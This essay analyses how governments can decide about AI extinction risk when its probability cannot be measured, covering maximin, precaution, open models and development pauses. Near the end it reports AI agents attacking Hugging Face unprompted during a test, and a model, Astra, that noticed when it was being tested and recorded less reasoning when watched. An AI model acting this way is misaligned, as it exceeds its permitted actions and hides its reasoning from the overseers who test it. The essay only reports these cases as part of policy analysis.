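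In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) argues that maximin is generally a bad rule for regulators because it tends to make people worse off. He lists four situations in which it might be attractive. In two of them, ordinary cost-benefit analysis may already justify eliminating the worst case. In the other two, regulators either can't assign probabilities or face a distribution in which very bad outcomes are unusually likely. He thinks these last two situations are difficult when eliminating the danger would be very expensive or would mean giving up large benefits.

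Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, looks more closely at cases without probabilities. He starts with the philosopher John Rawls, who thought maximin was reasonable when the chooser has no reliable probabilities, cares very little about gains above what the safe option guarantees, and would find the worst outcome of the other options unacceptable. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner illustrates this with a choice between an option that pays $100 or gets you shot and one that pays $50 or gets you a slap on the wrist. Someone who knows nothing about the probabilities should take the second, since an extra $50 isn't worth the danger of being shot. Gardiner adds that the threat has to be realistic.

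Sunstein's own conditions are similar. He thinks maximin makes most sense when one option's worst case is much worse than the other's, their possible gains are not hugely different, and avoiding the worst case doesn't impose very large losses. A regulator can often judge whether these conditions hold without probabilities. Suppose one option's outcomes range from −5 to 10 and the other's from −6 to 15. A regulator using maximin would choose the first, but that is sensible only if the difference between −5 and −6 matters a great deal, for example because lives depend on it.

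Jones's model meets these conditions only in some versions. With γ at 2, an AI that only speeds up growth raises welfare by 5%, from 325 to about 342, if all goes well, while extinction would reduce it to zero. That is close to Gardiner's example, and Sunstein's conditions support refusing the AI. If the AI also halves mortality, welfare rises to 458. Under log utility, faster growth alone raises it from 350 to 550. In both cases, refusing would mean giving up a large gain, so the case for maximin is much weaker.

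The main criticism of maximin is that it ignores how likely the worst case is. The economist Richard Musgrave argued in 1974 that only someone with infinite risk aversion would choose it. Sunstein gives the example of a choice between a gamble with a 99.9999% chance of great wealth and a tiny chance of disaster, and a certain bad outcome that is slightly better than the disaster. Maximin chooses the certain bad outcome, which would be absurd. He replies that the probabilities in this example are known, while defenders of maximin recommend it for cases where they are unknown. But he accepts that the criticism can succeed when regulators know that the probability falls within a low range, such as 0.02% to 0.05%.

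A defender of maximin therefore has to show that nobody can give even a range of probabilities, and Sunstein thinks such cases are rare in regulation. AI might be an exception. He doubts that anyone has a basis for saying whether the chance that it causes horrific harm within fifty years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%. He is not persuaded by the reply that people's choices reveal the probabilities they assign. An observer could also infer probabilities from his Labradors' choices about cars and strangers, but that doesn't mean the dogs never face uncertainty.

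Sunstein also worries that a society that spends heavily to eliminate every catastrophe whose probability it can't estimate may have nothing left for less severe harms that have a 90% chance of happening. And a technology with an unknown chance of disaster may also have an unknown chance of what he calls a "miracle", such as an enormous improvement in health. He concludes that no simple rule settles the hardest cases. Even so, he thinks strong protective measures are reasonable, including for AI, when a genuine catastrophe has an unknown probability and waiting to learn more would be imprudent.

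### From climate models to AI

Climate economists have used these rules for years. In 2013 Antony Millner, Simon Dietz and Geoffrey Heal applied smooth ambiguity to DICE, Nordhaus's climate model, because scientists had published many different probability distributions for climate sensitivity. They found that a planner who disliked ambiguity valued emissions cuts more, and in some plausible cases much more. In *Knightian uncertainty and endogenous growth*, Sterner and Hennlock used robust control in another climate model to avoid guessing the distributions of uncertain inputs.

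*Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) compares minimax regret with averaging several climate-economy models. Minimax regret leads to faster emissions cuts and less warming, because a planner's regret would be greatest if she cut slowly and both emissions and damages turned out to be high.

In these studies, disliking ambiguity supported stronger climate policy, but that result may depend on which inputs are ambiguous. *Ambiguity and model misspecification with potentially disruptive mitigation options* (Daumas, Rodriguez-Pardo and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to several ways of cutting emissions and includes uncertainty about the technologies as well as the climate. An economist who applied these rules to AI would have to take her range of probabilities from forecasters, without the kind of science that Millner, Dietz and Heal could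 draw on.

No published economic model of AI extinction seems to have applied one of these rules to a range of extinction probabilities. Growiec and Prettner instead solve for the risk a planner would tolerate. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses a single 15% probability of catastrophe to study when countries would choose to stop developing superintelligence. The paper describes this figure as evidence-based but notes in the same footnote that the surveys behind it face "significant model uncertainty".

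*Hedging the Singularity* (2026) also uses one extinction probability, in a model where households can veto AI development at a cost. A higher probability makes them less likely to use the veto, because they would use it mainly out of fear of surviving into a world where AI's owners take most of the income. If the model penalised extinction more heavily, a higher probability would make a veto more likely. An economist who added a range of probabilities to this model could therefore not assume that the top of the range always favours caution.

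The closest work is *Robust Social Planning* (2025) by Florian Mudekereza, an economist at MIT. It opens with a policymaker whose experts disagree about whether AI will improve medicine or cause extinction, and cites Jones. The rest of the paper is about planners in general, who want to combine people's beliefs and preferences but worry that all of the beliefs may be wrong. Mudekereza proves that if such a planner also respects certain kinds of agreement among the people she represents, she always adopts one person's belief instead of averaging everyone's. The February 2026 version, retitled *Robust Aggregation of Preferences*, keeps this result.

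The three forecasters in the earlier example put the risk at 0.01%, 1% and 20%. The planner would never use their mean of 7%. She would adopt the AI if she took her belief from either of the first two, and refuse it if she took it from the third. Mudekereza explains that the planner regards a mixture as a statistical artefact with less content than the beliefs it came from, and none of the three forecasters thinks the risk is 7%. The theorem doesn't identify the most accurate forecaster, so it gives a citizen no reason to trust the one the planner follows.

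Mudekereza's planner can combine people's beliefs if they have different tastes and at least some of them have a belief in common. AI risk forecasters might not meet the second condition. If the sceptics considered anything from 0.01% to 1% possible and the worried group anything from 5% to 40%, the two groups would have no probability in common. When the planner can combine beliefs, she gives more weight to people with narrower ranges, out of respect for their confidence. That would favour someone who is certain that AI will, or won't, cause extinction over a forecaster who admits that the risk could be anywhere from 1% to 10%.

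## Which way should an unmeasurable risk push policy?

Even if neither a single extinction probability nor a range is good enough to guide policy, governments still have to decide what AI companies may build and release. Some writers think companies should go ahead unless somebody can show that the danger is real. Others think companies should hold back until they can show that it isn't, and a third group thinks ignorance favours neither side.

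### Going ahead without evidence of danger

Narayanan and Kapoor ended their 2024 essay by advising governments not to restrict AI development. They recommended policies that suit a range of possible risks and are "on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible". They demanded justification only for estimates used to argue for restricting freedom, but said a low estimate would deserve the same scrutiny if anyone used it that way.

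*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay, calls the danger of an AI catastrophically pursuing the wrong goals "speculative", meaning that nobody knows whether the true risk is zero but research could find out. The essay's example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth until further measurements settled the matter. This definition could just as well support caution, since a government that expects an answer soon has a reason to delay anything it can't undo.

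The essay's main recommendation is resilience, which means preparing in advance to limit the damage when something goes wrong. Some measures would strengthen society in general, such as protecting the free press. Some would build knowledge by funding research and requiring AI developers to disclose more. Others would set up early warning systems and protect whistleblowers. Narayanan and Kapoor call all of these "no regret" policies because they would help however AI develops. They also want to promote competition and make powerful AI widely available, including through open releases. They admit that this could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, but still advise governments to pursue it cautiously and be ready to change course.

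That advice is hard to reconcile with another of their principles, that a policy should at least do no harm if the assumptions behind it turn out wrong. Once a company has released a model openly, anyone may have a copy, so a government that changed course could only stop later releases. Encouraging open releases makes sense if a dangerous superintelligence is unlikely enough, but that is a judgement about a probability that Narayanan and Kapoor say nobody can estimate.

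Their case against restrictions depends less on that judgement, because a restriction that doesn't work is a poor policy whether the extinction probability is 0.01% or 10%. They oppose what they call nonproliferation, which means using licences, export controls or bans on open models to limit who can obtain powerful AI. Many organisations already know how to build capable models, and the cost keeps falling, so they expect enforcement to fail or to require ever harsher measures. If only a few companies' models were available, a flaw in one could affect every product built on it, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

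Narayanan and Kapoor returned to the subject in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), a reply to Derek Thompson's *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). Thompson had argued that AI develops dangerous abilities its makers don't foresee, and that this could justify stopping companies from selling it. Narayanan and Kapoor do not rule out precaution, but they say it needs a stronger justification than a response to harm that has already happened. They ask for a stronger justification still if a measure restricts people who would not cause the harm themselves, such as companies whose tools a criminal might misuse, or if a government bypasses its normal procedures by declaring an emergency.

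They give examples of governments going too far. After the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, the first draft of a Senate bill would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information on the internet. The US government also restricted encryption software, which now protects online banking, until court rulings and executive action ended the restrictions. Meanwhile, defenders made the internet safer by paying people to report flaws and by improving browsers and operating systems.

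Computer worms did billions of dollars of damage, but people repaired it and learned from it. Nobody could recover from extinction, so resilience helps only if it prevents a disaster or keeps some people alive. Screening orders for synthetic biological materials, which Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, might stop somebody from making a deadly virus, but it would do little against an AI that had escaped human control and attacked people by other means.

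Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, argue that AI does harm when people deploy it, not when companies develop it, which gives governments many chances to intervene. A counterexample occurred in 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test, although nobody had asked them to. The attack caused little tangible damage, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI* (2026), but it shows that a developer can lose control of agents before selling them to anyone.

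### Radical uncertainty and the safe uncertainty fallacy

In *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, the economist Tyler Cowen (2023) argues more boldly for going ahead with AI. He writes that nobody foresaw what the printing press or fossil fuels would lead to, and nobody can foresee the effects of AI either. He recommends "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario, including extinction, as a distant possibility. He thinks people talk themselves into pessimism because it is much easier to describe how everything could end than how a changed society would hold together. He concludes that "we should take the plunge", though he supports AI safety research and has funded some.

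In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Alexander accuses Cowen, whose blog is Marginal Revolution (MR), of arguing that because nobody knows what will happen, everything will be fine. Alexander asks readers to imagine that astronomers spot an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching the Earth. Nobody would know what to expect, but he argues that this would not be a good reason to stop worrying.

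Alexander then looks for a version of Cowen's argument that works. One possibility is that things rarely kill humanity, so people should assume AI won't unless they have strong evidence that it will. But that depends on which past events they count. There have been about a hundred major inventions since farming began, and none killed everyone. A more intelligent species of human or near-human has also appeared about a dozen times, and by his account it wiped out its predecessor every time. The risk is near zero by the first count and near 100% by the second. Forecasters have the same difficulty in choosing a reference class.

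Counting possible outcomes doesn't give a reliable probability of extinction, because the result depends on how many outcomes someone lists. In Alexander's example of an alien ship, the aliens might be scientists, missionaries or long dead. If extinction is one of a hundred such possibilities, its probability comes out at about 1%, but someone could halve that figure by inventing another hundred peaceful explanations, without learning anything about the ship. Alexander also argues that a lack of proof doesn't make a risk zero. He recalls that early in the Covid-19 pandemic, doctors said there was no evidence that the virus could spread between people, when nobody had yet studied the question.

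A commenter on *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential Risk* similarly argues that an engineer can tell that a reactor design might melt down without knowing how nuclear power will change society. Cowen's examples show that people can't predict a technology's long-run effects, but some arguments about AI concern a particular way it could fail soon after people build it.

Cowen's better argument is that keeping the world as it is was never an option. He expects China to build AI if Americans wait, and he sees no prospect of an international agreement. As in the earlier example of a rival with a riskier AI, this could make going ahead the better choice even if the extinction probability were high. But the argument relies on a forecast of what China would do. His statement that the good from AI will considerably outweigh the bad is also a forecast, and someone agnostic about all long-run effects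 couldn't make it.

In a later interview, Cowen argued more openly that the burden of proof falls on people who fear extinction. According to EconTalk's *Tyler Cowen on the Risks and Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he said they need to make a more convincing case and are too willing to give up freedom to reduce a risk that is far from certain.

### Policies that help whether the risk is small or large

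Alexander's reply shows that uncertainty doesn't make AI safe, but it doesn't show that governments should restrict AI. Aryeh Englander, a reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 essay, was happy for governments to choose policies that would help even if the risk is negligible, but asked whether those policies shouldn't also help if the risk is high. The table applies both tests to policies that Narayanan and Kapoor discuss.

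| Policy | If the risk is negligible | If the risk is high |
|---|---|---|
| Research, disclosure rules, whistleblower protection | helps | helps, but may not be enough |
| Open models and more competition | helps | may make a dangerous AI harder to control |
| Licences for developers, no open models | restricts freedom and concentrates the market | may contain a dangerous AI, if governments can enforce it |

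Only research, disclosure rules and whistleblower protection pass both tests. Narayanan and Kapoor's test excludes licences, and Englander's addition excludes open models too.

Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, reach a similar conclusion from a different starting point. They assume there is a real possibility that someone will develop AI as transformative as the industrial revolution within ten years, and "profound uncertainty" about its dangers. Governments need years to build the expertise to oversee such a technology, so they want governments to start before it exists. A government with trained inspectors and good information could decide whether to restrict or permit the technology once it knew more.

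However, requiring a policy to help in both cases leaves only mild measures, which would be a poor response if the risk really were 10%. Any stronger policy will look like a mistake at one end of the range. A government that wants to do more has to decide which mistake would be worse, or which end is more likely, and Englander's test doesn't help with either decision.

### Holding back until there is evidence of safety

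Supporters of precaution put the burden on developers. The Irish Times' *‘I told you so’ will be too late* (2026) argues that slowing down is rational when risks are unknown and may be huge and hard to contain. It adds that governments already regulate banking, drug manufacture and nuclear energy, which can also do enormous damage.

The legal scholar Noam Kolt (2024) gives a separate reason, which is that the organisations building AI are under pressure to outpace their competitors and are unlikely to bear the cost of the harm their technology does to society. A company that keeps the profit from a release but pays for little of the damage will take more risk than the public would want. This is true even of extinction, because the deaths of the company's owners would be a tiny part of the loss.

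The usual objection to precaution is that it could justify action against any catastrophe somebody can imagine. Narayanan and Kapoor compare some arguments about extinction with Pascal's wager, which holds that people should believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal happiness outweighs any earthly loss. If extinction is infinitely bad because it prevents all future lives, then any probability above zero makes avoiding it everyone's top priority, and the same reasoning would require governments to prepare for an alien invasion.

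Part of the problem comes from treating the loss as infinite. If it is finite, as in Jones's model, a tiny probability counts for little. At $10 million a life, removing a one-in-a-billion risk to 340 million Americans would be worth $3.4 million. The rest of the problem is that people can imagine catastrophes on both sides. AI might kill everyone, but so might a plague that AI could have cured if someone had built it. Cowen mentions that AI could help with other existential risks. If a mere possibility were enough to justify a policy, a government would have equally good reasons to ban AI and to speed it up.

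A supporter of precaution can reply that developers should have to disprove a danger only once the evidence for it passes some threshold. Governments can ignore the risk of an alien invasion because nobody has seen any aliens, but they couldn't ignore Alexander's starship once astronomers had spotted it. For a technology, the evidence might be a plausible mechanism and smaller failures of the same kind. Agents that attack the wrong targets are arguably such a failure, so the case for precaution became stronger in 2026.

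Somebody still has to decide how much evidence is enough for governments to act. If the threshold is too low, they will act on imagined dangers, and if it is too high, they will wait for proof of harm. Choosing the threshold therefore requires a rough judgement about how likely a danger has to be. But once it is set, other people can check whether the evidence exists, whereas they can't check an estimate that the risk of extinction is 1%.

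The claim that nobody can measure the risk is not enough to justify any of these policies. Each also depends on a view about who has the burden of proof when the risk is unknown. Narayanan and Kapoor put it on people who want to restrict others' freedom, while supporters of precaution put it on people who expose others to danger. Englander's test puts it equally on both, because it rejects a policy that does badly in either case. Better forecasting would not show which of these views is right.

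### Thresholds and pauses

Recent proposals tend to tie restrictions to what an AI can do. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, a leading AI company, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. According to NDTV Profit, he suggests checkpoints at which a model that reached a set level of capability could not be developed further or deployed without evidence of particular safety properties. Tech Policy Press's *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI* (2026) reports that he had already proposed independent tests for every model trained with more than a certain amount of computation.

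In a sequel that November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei argues that the danger from AI depends on how carefully developers train, test and guard their models, and rejects the idea that building it is like rolling dice with a fixed probability of disaster. This is a fair criticism of Jones's adoption model, whose planner can't make the AI safer, but not of his spending model. Still, the risk that remains after people have reduced it has some size. Amodei says that the right choices can make the risks "very small", but Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it.

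Amodei also wants independent agencies to be able to block models that pose an unacceptable risk, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* (2026). Anthropic has delayed training its next leading model by at least six weeks, and Amodei says no safety incident prompted the delay. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He wants companies to pause research as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate a deal with China. Neither he nor Amodei gives a number for "very small", but they disagree about how dangerous AI would still be after a short delay.

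In Jones's adoption model, the best length of a delay depends heavily on the extinction probability. The figures here are this report's own calculations from the model, with γ at 2 and growth of 10% a year with the AI. If the one-time risk is 1%, delaying the AI by six weeks reduces each person's welfare by about as much as losing 25 days of today's consumption. The delay is worthwhile if the extra safety work lowers the risk from 1% to 0.98%. A five-year delay would have to lower it from 1% to 0.13%. If the risk starts at only 0.1%, no delay longer than about six months is worthwhile, even if it eliminates the risk.

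A short pause may not need such a calculation. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) describes how OpenAI found that its new model, Astra, was extremely good at hacking, and stopped its biggest training run for a few weeks to tighten security and run more tests. Other people can repeat a hacking test, and economists can price the damage from ordinary cyberattacks, so OpenAI could justify a few weeks' delay without mentioning extinction. A government could justify a short pause in the same way if preventing the lesser harms was worth the cost on its own, but it would struggle to justify many years of delay this way.

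Rules based on tests also have to specify what happens when the tests are inconclusive. About half the time, Astra detected that it was being tested, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that somebody was reading it. According to 80,000 Hours, the testers told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. A strict version of Amodei's checkpoints would have required the company to hold it back for lack of evidence. The same test results could therefore lead to opposite decisions, depending on who has the burden of proof. OpenAI's safety framework also allows the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protections, so the requirements could loosen without any new evidence about the danger.
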